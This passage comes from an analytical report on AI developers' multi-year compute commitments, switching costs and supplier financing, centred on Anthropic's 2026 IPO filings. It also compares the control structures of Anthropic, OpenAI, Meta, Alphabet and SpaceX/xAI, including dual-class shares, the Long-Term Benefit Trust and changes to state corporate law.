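
| | Stay with A | Move to B |
|---|---|---|
| With no commitment | $6.0 billion | 4.5 + 0.3 = $4.8 billion |
| With the commitment | $6.0 billion | 6.0 + 4.5 + 0.3 = $10.8 billion |

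The developer would save $1.2 billion by moving if it had no commitment, but with the commitment, moving costs $4.8 billion more than staying. Even if B charged nothing, leaving would cost the developer $6.3 billion, which is $0.3 billion more than staying. B would therefore have to pay the developer more than $0.3 billion to win the work.

B can still compete for any work beyond the commitment. Suppose the developer needs additional computing power that would cost X billion dollars at A's prices. B charges three-quarters as much, so its offer is better if 0.75X + 0.3 is less than X, that is, if X is more than 1.2. A developer whose needs are growing quickly can bring in new suppliers while its old commitments are still running. If its growth stops, those commitments may cover everything it needs, leaving no work for rivals to bid on.

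Technical switching costs are the time and money it takes to make models run elsewhere. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and staff found changes to its public code suggesting that the move was still under way 17 months later. When staff wrote, Amazon and Google offered their own chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that relied on those chips had to change both chip and cloud at once. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, runs only on Nvidia's chips, and Amazon's equivalent runs only on Amazon's. Some clouds also charge customers egress fees to move their data out.

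Engineers can make it technically easier to change supplier before a developer needs to. Forlini reports from Anthropic's prospectus that the company spent years building software that divides its work among several companies' chips. But engineering can't reduce a contract's minimum commitment, so a developer whose software runs anywhere may still have to pay its present supplier for years.

### Ferguson's dissent

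Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted to publish the report but objected to its fifth section, in which staff discussed switching costs and other possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported, he argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about those partnerships. He pointed out that staff themselves had said the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their work. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

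Ferguson thought AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the dominance of the large technology companies, and he wanted the FTC to make sure those companies did not weaken that challenge by controlling AI developers. He also feared that hasty regulation would stifle the technology or drive it abroad.

Ferguson's objection is persuasive where staff speculated about markets. Whether a partnership harms competition depends on what alternatives rivals and customers have, and staff had not asked them. But much of the discussion of switching costs involves no forecast. If a contract requires a developer to spend $4 billion with one supplier over five years, leaving during those years becomes more expensive, whatever happens to the market. Readers can check this from the contract with some arithmetic. If they followed Ferguson's advice to skip the whole section, they would miss this analysis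 as well as the speculation.

### From exclusive rights to minimum payments

One of the staff's worries, that exclusivity would keep developers from using several clouds, began to look dated four days after the report appeared. On 21 January 2025, Microsoft announced that it would keep a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new capacity, but that OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, in an agreement that also committed OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

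OpenAI and Anthropic now both rent from several clouds, so Ferguson can fairly say that this part of the staff's speculation has not held up. The clause that prevented OpenAI from using other suppliers is gone, but a developer with several very large commitments may have little money or computing work left for a new supplier. An observer who recorded only exclusivity clauses would have missed such commitments and concluded in October 2025 that OpenAI was no longer tied to Microsoft.

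### What Anthropic has promised to pay

To go public in November 2026, Anthropic had to describe its contracts to investors. Its original prospectus of 26 October listed minimum payments of $114.5 billion to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. A week later an amendment raised Google's minimum to $121.3 billion, bringing the total to $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

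Of the published totals, this is the closest to a minimum spend. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if Microsoft does not deliver the capacity. The Google and Microsoft agreements run until 2033, and the Amazon agreement runs until 2036. Spread evenly over their terms, the agreements cost about $34 billion a year.

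Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029 under two contracts, but it can leave both early. Payments reach about $3.1 billion a month when SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Either side can give 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, both contracts would be over by the end of May. From December until then, it would have to pay at most six months at the full rate, or $18.6 billion, which is less than a sixth of the published figure.

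Other contracts may never start. Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November put its total commitments at about $895.4 billion. Of this, $213.8 billion carried termination rights or depended on conditions, such as the supplier obtaining finance, buildings or permits. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculated that Anthropic expected to pay only 2 per cent of the conditional sum before October 2027. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda cannot secure a lease for its data centre.

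The press reported several other totals. A Reuters story, published by KSL as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, used a confidential draft of the prospectus. Kahn's *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) and Forlini used the October version. The latest total, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), comes from an amendment of 10 November.

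| Total | What it counts | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion (Sean) | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | A floor, if the suppliers deliver |
| $389.9 billion (Kahn) | The October minimums for the same three, $269.4 billion, plus SpaceXAI's $120.5 billion | A floor added to a ceiling |
| $475 billion (Kahn) | The $389.9 billion plus deals with other clouds, including Nscale and Lambda | Mixed |
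| $518 billion (KSL) | Expected spending with six partners over a decade | Mostly not cancellable |
| $542–567 billion (Forlini) | $417 billion of agreements, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028–2031 | Includes an estimate that varies with delivery and price |
| Up to $750 billion (Kahn) | Cloud purchases plus chip leases | A ceiling |
| $895.4 billion (Cape Fear Advisors) | Commitments of every kind on 2 November | Includes $213.8 billion that is conditional or terminable |
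| $900.9 billion (EconoTimes) | Purchase and lease obligations on 10 November, mostly for computing | Payments run until 2045 |

Kahn describes the $389.9 billion as a minimum, but it equals the three October minimums plus the most that Anthropic could pay SpaceXAI. Using it to measure switching costs would count $120.5 billion as locked in, although Anthropic can escape most of that. Counting only the $276.2 billion would be too low, because it omits long leases of chips and data centres that may be just as hard to leave as a cloud contract. Those leases are included in the roughly $681.6 billion that remains after subtracting the conditional and terminable sums from the $895.4 billion.

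Anthropic could afford its bills in the autumn of 2026. It expected to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September, about four times its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, and it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. The bills rise steeply after that. According to the November filing, $70.7 billion is due in the first 12 months and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, which means payments average about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. If all the planned capacity arrives, Anthropic's annual revenue must grow by about 70 per cent from its third-quarter rate to equal that average.

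A company's commitments to a supplier can grow while becoming a smaller share of its revenue. In 2023 Anthropic promised Amazon at least $4 billion over five years, or $0.8 billion a year. It now owes Amazon an average of $11 billion a year, nearly 14 times as much. But AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $1 billion at the start of 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was about $68 billion. Amazon's minimum fell from roughly 80 per cent of revenue to 16 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is probably too low, because it omits any commitment attached to Amazon's later investments. Anthropic has become less tied to Amazon, but its obligations to its suppliers as a group are far larger.

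### The price of staying flexible

Anthropic also buys computing power on short contracts, which it can drop more easily. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of capacity this way and told investors that it cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the short-term purchases and to a $2.0 billion accounting charge for matching donations.

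A long commitment is partly a fair exchange, because the supplier gets income it can rely on when it builds and the customer gets a lower price. A developer that insisted on the right to leave every supplier at short notice would pay more per unit of computing power and might fall behind rivals that accepted long contracts. Developers are therefore unlikely to protect their independence by refusing such contracts.

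Developers now pass the same terms on to their customers. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who paid by use. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving them to multi-year contracts with fixed minimums in return for discounts. These contracts would make Anthropic financially safer by matching its income more closely to its obligations, but would also make it harder for companies that build on its models to change developer.

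### Suppliers as lenders

Amazon and Google still invest in Anthropic, which is also their customer, on a much larger scale than when the FTC investigated. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under a March 2026 agreement and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until the end of 2030. This additional money depends partly on conditions in Anthropic's computing agreements with other companies and partly on revenue targets, and Google can defer some of it if Anthropic misses the targets. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares and offered up to $15 billion more, in instalments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its agreements with Amazon.

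Amazon's instalments create a switching cost that no contract would list as a penalty. If Anthropic moved work from Amazon to a rival, it might reach the milestones later and so wait longer for the money. In 2025, FTC staff had raised the possibility that developers might have to stay on an investor's cloud to receive further investment.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans, which it could not convert into shares without exceeding a 12 per cent limit on its ownership. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under other agreements, so it depends less on Anthropic's cash than an ordinary lender would. Each investor can waive its own ownership limit, 12 per cent for Amazon and 14.99 per cent for Google, so the limits offer less protection than they appear to.

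Broadcom guarantees Anthropic's lease of Google-designed chips and will also accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, to cover the rent. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, which is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion with annual compounding. Anthropic can use the notes to survive a bad year, but it would then owe more to a supplier.

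Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly "strategic business partners". Their influence comes from contracts and loans, so a register of votes would leave out nearly all of it.

### When the supplier needs the customer

A supplier can depend on a single customer for revenue as well as for the use of its chips. One unnamed customer provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or $5.03 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Amazon's cloud business is less exposed, since Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals about 19 per cent of the $578 billion in orders that Amazon had yet to fulfil at the end of September.

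An investor would struggle to find Anthropic's largest supply arrangements in its suppliers' filings. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the two largest, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only within larger totals. Smaller suppliers are more likely to disclose their arrangements separately, so someone who searched suppliers' filings for Anthropic's name would find the minor contracts first.

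Interlinked deals also concentrate losses. If Anthropic failed, Amazon's shares in it would lose value, its loans might go unpaid and its expected cloud income would disappear, all at once. Amazon could absorb these losses, but some other suppliers might not be able to. Many smaller cloud companies borrow to buy chips and build data centres, and lenders accept the risk because a developer has signed a long contract. Anthropic, in turn, warned investors that it might not receive capacity if its suppliers could no longer borrow.

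The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, described in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) how companies were shifting from funding AI investment with their own cash flow to borrowing, increasingly through private credit, or loans from investment funds instead of banks. The Bank of England warned in its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* that deeper links between AI companies and credit markets, and among the companies themselves, could increase losses on lending if share prices fell sharply. Neither institution predicted when this might happen.

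A bust could leave power more concentrated than the boom did. A small cloud company with heavy debts and one large customer may fail when that customer cuts its spending. Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn cash from other businesses, so they could buy the failed company's data centres cheaply and hire its engineers. Elon Musk made a similar argument in October 2026. He wrote that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, and he forecast widespread failures and mergers among the more than 200 smaller cloud companies. Musk controls SpaceX, which competes with those companies and would gain from their failure, so his account needs independent confirmation.

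A weakness in this argument is that a bust would also release chips and buildings at low prices, which new developers could rent. Cheap fibre-optic cable left over from the telecommunications crash of 2001 helped a later generation of internet companies. Which effect would be stronger depends on who still has money to buy, whether competition authorities would permit the purchases, and how carefully the developers have planned. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company based its commitments on a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considered possible. That estimate still leaves about a one in ten chance of a worse outcome, which would probably affect all of a supplier's developer customers at once.

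### How these deals may have widened competition

Anthropic and OpenAI might not have become serious rivals to Google without money from large cloud providers. Amodei estimated that training a leading model cost close to $1 billion in 2024, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion within two years. Few investors could provide such sums, and fewer could also supply scarce chips. FTC staff found that some partners received much larger discounts than some of those advertised publicly. At least one company believed that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way for developers to get enough computing power to stay ahead. The providers also sell their partners' models to their own many customers, which helps young developers reach buyers.

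Customers have benefited because they can choose among several leading developers, and Amazon now sells another company's models that compete with its own. Google could fund its models from advertising income, so it might have faced fewer challengers in AI if the law had forbidden cloud providers to invest in developers.

This is strong evidence that the early deals brought new developers into the market, but weaker evidence that the restrictive terms were necessary. FTC staff could not tell whether developers would have obtained the money and computing power without those terms. Anthropic later found other investors. It raised $13 billion in September 2025 in a round led by the investment firm ICONIQ, and $30 billion in February 2026 in a round led by GIC and Coatue, although the second sum included some money from Microsoft and Nvidia. Its minimum commitments still grew, most likely because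 by then it needed scarce computing power more than it needed its suppliers' capital. If so, limiting investment by cloud providers would leave much of the present lock-in in place.

New developers face an obstacle that the first ones did not, because large customers have reserved much of the computing capacity under construction, some of it into the 2030s. Already in 2023, one cloud provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and could not commit to long contracts.

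### Rules that make switching cheaper

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets cloud customers begin a switch with no more than two months' notice and normally gives the old provider 30 days to complete it. Providers may charge only what the switch costs them, and nothing from 12 January 2027. But the Act allows fixed-term contracts and penalties for ending them early, and it exempts largely custom-built services from the ban on switching charges. It also covers only customers in the EU, and the largest AI contracts are between American companies.

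Even if the Act applied in full to the developer in the example, it would remove only the part of the $0.3 billion moving cost that consisted of charges from supplier A. The $6 billion commitment would remain, and leaving would still cost at least $10.5 billion. The Act helps ordinary businesses whose data are expensive to extract, but it does little for a customer that has already committed to pay for the service.

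The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) completed an investigation of the general cloud market in July 2025. The inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British customers' spending, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider each year. It criticised egress fees, technical barriers and Microsoft's software licensing, and recommended that the CMA consider using its newer powers to impose rules on the two companies. It did not find that discounts for committed spending harmed competition. This is evidence against assuming that every spending commitment locks customers in, but the inquiry concerned ordinary cloud customers, few of whom sign contracts as large as an AI developer's or take investment from their supplier.

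In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which would subject them to extra obligations. It aimed to finish within about a year. In Britain, the CMA reviewed the three partnerships that the FTC had studied and concluded between September 2024 and March 2025 that none qualified for a full merger investigation. Its test concerned influence over the developer and the size of the business, so a large bill for computing power did not meet either criterion.

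A right to resell unused capacity would address minimum commitments more directly. Judging by B's price, supplier A's capacity would sell for about $4.5 billion on the open market. If the developer could resell it at that price, leaving would cost 10.8 − 4.5 = $6.3 billion, only $0.3 billion more than staying, so the developer could afford to leave if A imposed unacceptable conditions. Suppliers would have good reason to resist such a right, because their customers could then compete with them. The resale price would also collapse in a bust, when a developer would most want to sell.

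## Corporate structures that keep shareholders from deciding

Amazon and Google together owned 28 per cent of Anthropic after it went public in November 2026, but neither could vote on who should run it. Investors who bought Anthropic's ordinary shares can vote, but the founders can outvote them all. Founders also control the votes at several other large AI companies. This affects accountability because shareholders are among the few outsiders with the legal power to replace a company's directors.

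### What shareholders can normally do

Shareholders elect a company's directors and can remove or sue them. Anthropic pointed out in a 2023 statement that only shareholders have these rights, so customers, workers and the general public do not. In Delaware, where Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated, shareholders also vote on mergers and on changes to the charter, a company's founding document. They can inspect some company records if they have a proper reason, such as suspected wrongdoing.

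Directors and executives, not shareholders, decide whether to release a model or sign a ten-year contract for computing power. Shareholders influence these decisions mainly through their power to replace directors. Founders who want to stay in charge therefore seek voting control, which is the power to decide shareholder votes. They can hold it without owning a matching share of the company.

Most do this by giving themselves shares with ten votes each and selling shares with one vote. If a founder owns a fraction f of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one-vote shares, the founder's fraction of the votes is:

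10f / (1 + 9f)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder who owns slightly more than 9.1 per cent of the company has a majority of the votes and can win every ordinary vote.

Meta uses this structure. According to its 2025 proxy statement, the document a listed company sends shareholders before its annual meeting, Mark Zuckerberg held about 61 per cent of the votes. He owned between 13 and 14 per cent of the stock. If Meta enlarged its stock by 5 per cent by issuing new one-vote shares, his share of the votes would fall to about 60 per cent.

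Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a class of shares with no votes, which it can issue without reducing anyone's voting power. According to its annual report for 2024, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held a little over half of the votes. Neither has a majority alone, so other shareholders could decide a vote if the two disagreed.

SpaceX bought the developer xAI in February 2026, so Elon Musk's voting control of SpaceX now extends to xAI's models. According to earlier SpaceX filings with the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses its satellites, Musk held about 42 per cent of the equity and 79 per cent of the votes. SpaceX paid for xAI in new shares, so his present percentages will differ.

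### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until the company prepared to go public. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes five classes of shares.

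| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, with 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
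| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Let A be the number of Class A votes and F the number of votes attached to the founders' single share. The charter fixes F so that F / (F + A) = 0.501, which gives:

F = (0.501 / 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004 × A

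If there are 12 billion Class A votes, the founders' Class F share carries about 12.05 billion. The founders would win by about 48 million votes even if every other voting shareholder opposed them. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, the Class F share's votes would also double, so the founders would keep their majority. Zuckerberg would eventually lose his majority if Meta kept selling one-vote shares.

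The founders' lead is larger than these figures show, because they also own Class A shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion in total. It also reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, which implies roughly 17 billion shares before the offering. Adding the new shares and removing the non-voting ones leaves at most about 12 billion in Class A. On that estimate, the founders can cast around 57 per cent of the general vote, and the investors who bought the 1.127 billion shares sold in the offering (Anthropic, 2026, announced at closing) can cast about 5 per cent.

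Anthropic told those investors as much. Lichtenberg quotes its warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. On the same rough numbers, this would reduce their combined ownership from about 9 per cent to less than 2 per cent, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1 per cent of the vote. They may also keep some of the votes on the shares they donate. Rijo found in the exhibits to the filing that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares held by two charities.

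A majority of the founders who remain members of their joint company must agree on how to vote the Class F share. That takes four people while all seven remain, but the number falls as founders leave. With three left, two could cast 50.1 per cent of the vote. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders can decide the matter. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

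Even after that, other shareholders would not quickly gain control of the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the directors would then divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Delaware law normally lets shareholders remove directors from such a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, so shareholders who merely disliked the board's strategy would have to wait for the next elections.

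### The trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that this legal form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. The company added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to make some directors accountable to a body other than shareholders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an explanation by the trust's legal designers, calls the trust the company's main innovation.

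The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. It elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Delaware law requires the board to approve a merger or charter change before shareholders vote on it. If all seven seats are full, the founders therefore need the support of at least one director chosen by the trust. The board also needs the founders' votes. The founders and the trust's directors can usually block each other on major changes, but the other shareholders cannot block either side.

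Outside investors had a little more power while Anthropic was private. In 2023 the company created a board seat for them so that their views would be represented "into the future". They still held it in October 2026, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed the directors on LessWrong. Two seats then belonged to ordinary shareholders, one to investors with preferred shares and four to the trust. The general vote, in which the founders have a majority, now decides all three seats outside the trust's control.

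The trust also needs to fill its seats to keep its majority. When loops compiled the list, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei could have cast the deciding vote if the two groups had disagreed.

The trust cannot directly order Anthropic to delay a model. According to the filing, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence decisions mainly by choosing directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The board's role in such a decision is also uncertain. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

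The trustees choose their own successors and can renew their one-year terms without limit. They must give the board's nominating committee advance notice of an appointment. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts controlled companies, in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. KSL attributes Anthropic's controlled status to the public-interest trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used the resulting exemption to put a founder on the committee.

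### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as an experiment and said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. AI Lab Watch objected that the company had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

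Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that preferred Anthropic's model to OpenAI's and singled out the power of a supermajority of investors to terminate the trust. People who want the trust to resist investors will see that power as a loophole, while those more worried about trustees who perform badly and keep reappointing one another will see it as one of the few remedies available.

The public documents did not show how shareholders would bypass the trustees. In the charter that loops examined, converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required both the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. Loops inferred that any way to bypass the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

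The prospectus indicated that the founders and employees now have this power. After reading the October version, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that the employees' shares would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate questions. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's independence from the founders depends partly on whether the employees side with them.

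Staff might defend the trust, since many of them presumably joined Anthropic because of its stated mission. But they work for the founders, and in the best-known precedent, staff sided with the chief executive against the board. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees revolted and he returned within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about safety.

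The main terms did not change between the first filing and the sale. The covers of Anthropic's October filing and November amendment describe the same five classes, the same 50.1 per cent and the same role for the trust. These terms differ only in when the employees' shares are authorised, which is upon completion of the offering in the October filing and immediately before completion in the amendment. Zinner's account of the final prospectus also gives the founders 50.1 per cent and the trust four of the seven seats, with an additional approval requirement for one of them.

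Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the trust might lose its share. KSL reports that even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. Such provisions restrain a board only if somebody enforces them. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of a listed public benefit corporation's stock, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue to enforce them. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. Large investors can easily meet this requirement, but a person harmed by an AI system who owns no shares cannot sue on this ground.

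### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company, although it owns only 26 per cent of that company. OpenAI agreed the terms of this structure with California's attorney general and adopted it in October 2025, when it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation.

The agreement lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, a power that Anthropic's trust lacks. Under OpenAI's internal procedures, Altman or a person he designates first decides whether the model is safe enough.

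The foundation's independence is less clear, since many of its directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this by giving some people a seat only at the foundation. They include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who was one of Anthropic's first trustees and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

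OpenAI might also seek to change the agreement. One expert told Fortune that if the structure made it hard to go public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general for new terms.

### Who can remove the decision-makers

All these companies limit what ordinary shareholders can decide, but they give the decisions to different people. To tell whether a structure serves insiders or a public purpose, an observer can check who can remove the people in charge, and on what grounds.

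| Company | Who elects most directors | Who can remove or overrule the people who elect them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Other trustees, who decide on reappointment each year; founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's own board; a court, if state attorneys general show a breach of its charitable duties |
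| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody, while he keeps his majority |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | Nobody, while they keep their majority and vote together |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk | Nobody, while he keeps his majority |

At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace directors for any reason, and no one can take those votes from him. He has the general legal duties of a controlling shareholder, but a court could not require him to use his power for a particular purpose. Some founders in this position may run their companies responsibly. If a founder does not, other shareholders can sell their shares or sue, but they cannot vote the founder out.

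OpenAI's foundation comes closest to accountability as Bovens defines it, because the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware can require its directors to explain themselves and can ask a court to impose consequences. Their legal grounds are narrow, since they can act against directors who neglect a charity's purpose but not against those who pursue it with poor judgement. An attorney general who agreed to loosen the conditions would also weaken this check.

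Anthropic's trust falls between these two arrangements. The directors it elects must answer to people who gain nothing from higher profits, unlike directors elected by a founder with a private majority. But hardly anyone outside Anthropic can question the trustees. The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries, and usually only a person designated in the trust document can ask a court to enforce that aim. Anthropic's own board chose the first trustees. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people.

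The trustees' expertise matters too. In October 2026 they were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thought the group looked designed for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. The trustees could hire technical advisers, but might find it hard to overrule executives who know far more about the models.

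Public-purpose structures can also be temporary. Musk founded xAI in Nevada as a public benefit corporation in 2023. CNBC later reported that the company had given up that status by May 2024, a change few people noticed at the time.

### How state law limits lawsuits and records

Shareholders who can never win a vote still have the right to inspect company records and to sue. How useful those rights are depends on the law of the state where the company is incorporated, and a company can choose that state regardless of where it does business. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Tesla's pay award to Elon Musk, worth about $56 billion. Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation to Texas the next month and Tesla's in June. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025, after both Delaware and Texas had changed their corporate laws.

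Delaware changed its corporate law in March 2025, after several companies had left or threatened to leave. Previously, to avoid close court scrutiny of a deal with its controlling shareholder, a company generally needed approval from both independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders. Now either is enough, unless the controlling shareholder is buying out everyone else. The law also mostly limits shareholders' inspections of company records to formal documents such as board minutes. This makes it much harder to obtain emails and text messages, where investigators often find the reasons for a decision.

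Texas went further in May 2025, when it allowed listed companies to set a minimum shareholding of up to 3 per cent for suing directors on the company's behalf. In Delaware, the owner of a single share can usually bring such a case. Reuters put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion. At that value, a 3 per cent stake would be worth $45 billion, and very few investors could hold that much in one stock.

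Another Texas law lets some listed companies restrict shareholder proposals, the resolutions that investors put to a vote at annual meetings. A company that adopts the rule can require a proposer to hold $1 million or 3 per cent of its stock for six months, and to solicit the holders of 67 per cent of the votes. If a founder has 79 per cent of the votes, a critic would have to solicit the founder's support, because everyone else has only 21 per cent.

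Nevada already protected directors from personal liability except for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of the law. In 2025 it narrowed the duties of controlling shareholders and let companies require that a judge, not a jury, decide internal disputes.

Forced arbitration clauses could keep these disputes out of court by requiring shareholders to take their claims to a private arbitrator, usually confidentially and often individually. The Securities and Exchange Commission had long discouraged companies from going public with these clauses, but it announced in September 2025 that the clauses would no longer delay an offering. Delaware had just amended its law so that a company cannot bar shareholders from all Delaware courts, which appears to rule out forced arbitration for companies incorporated there. Texas has not adopted a similar ban.

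Supporters of these changes argue that lawyers often used clients with tiny holdings to bring weak cases, and that all shareholders bore the cost when companies settled. This complaint is reasonable when shareholders can vote out a bad board, but less persuasive when a founder controls the company, because outside shareholders then have no other formal way to challenge a decision. Anthropic's shareholders keep somewhat stronger rights than those of a Texas company because Anthropic stayed in Delaware, but a future board and the founders could agree to move it.

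### The case for insulation and the case against it

Anthropic's argument for insulating directors from shareholders starts from externalities, the costs and benefits that a company's activities impose on people who did not agree to them. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn a developer an extra $5 billion but carry a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage to the public. The expected damage is $10 billion. If the developer could expect to pay only a tenth of this in compensation, its shareholders would gain $5 billion − $1 billion = $4 billion on average, while society as a whole would lose $10 billion − $5 billion = $5 billion. Directors who refused to release the model early would be acting responsibly, but shareholders who cared only about the developer's profits would have a motive to replace them.

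Many large shareholders would weigh the delay differently. A pension fund that owns part of nearly every listed company would also lose money if an AI accident damaged its other holdings, so it might prefer the delay. Insulating the board from shareholders would then reduce the influence of an investor who agreed with the cautious directors.

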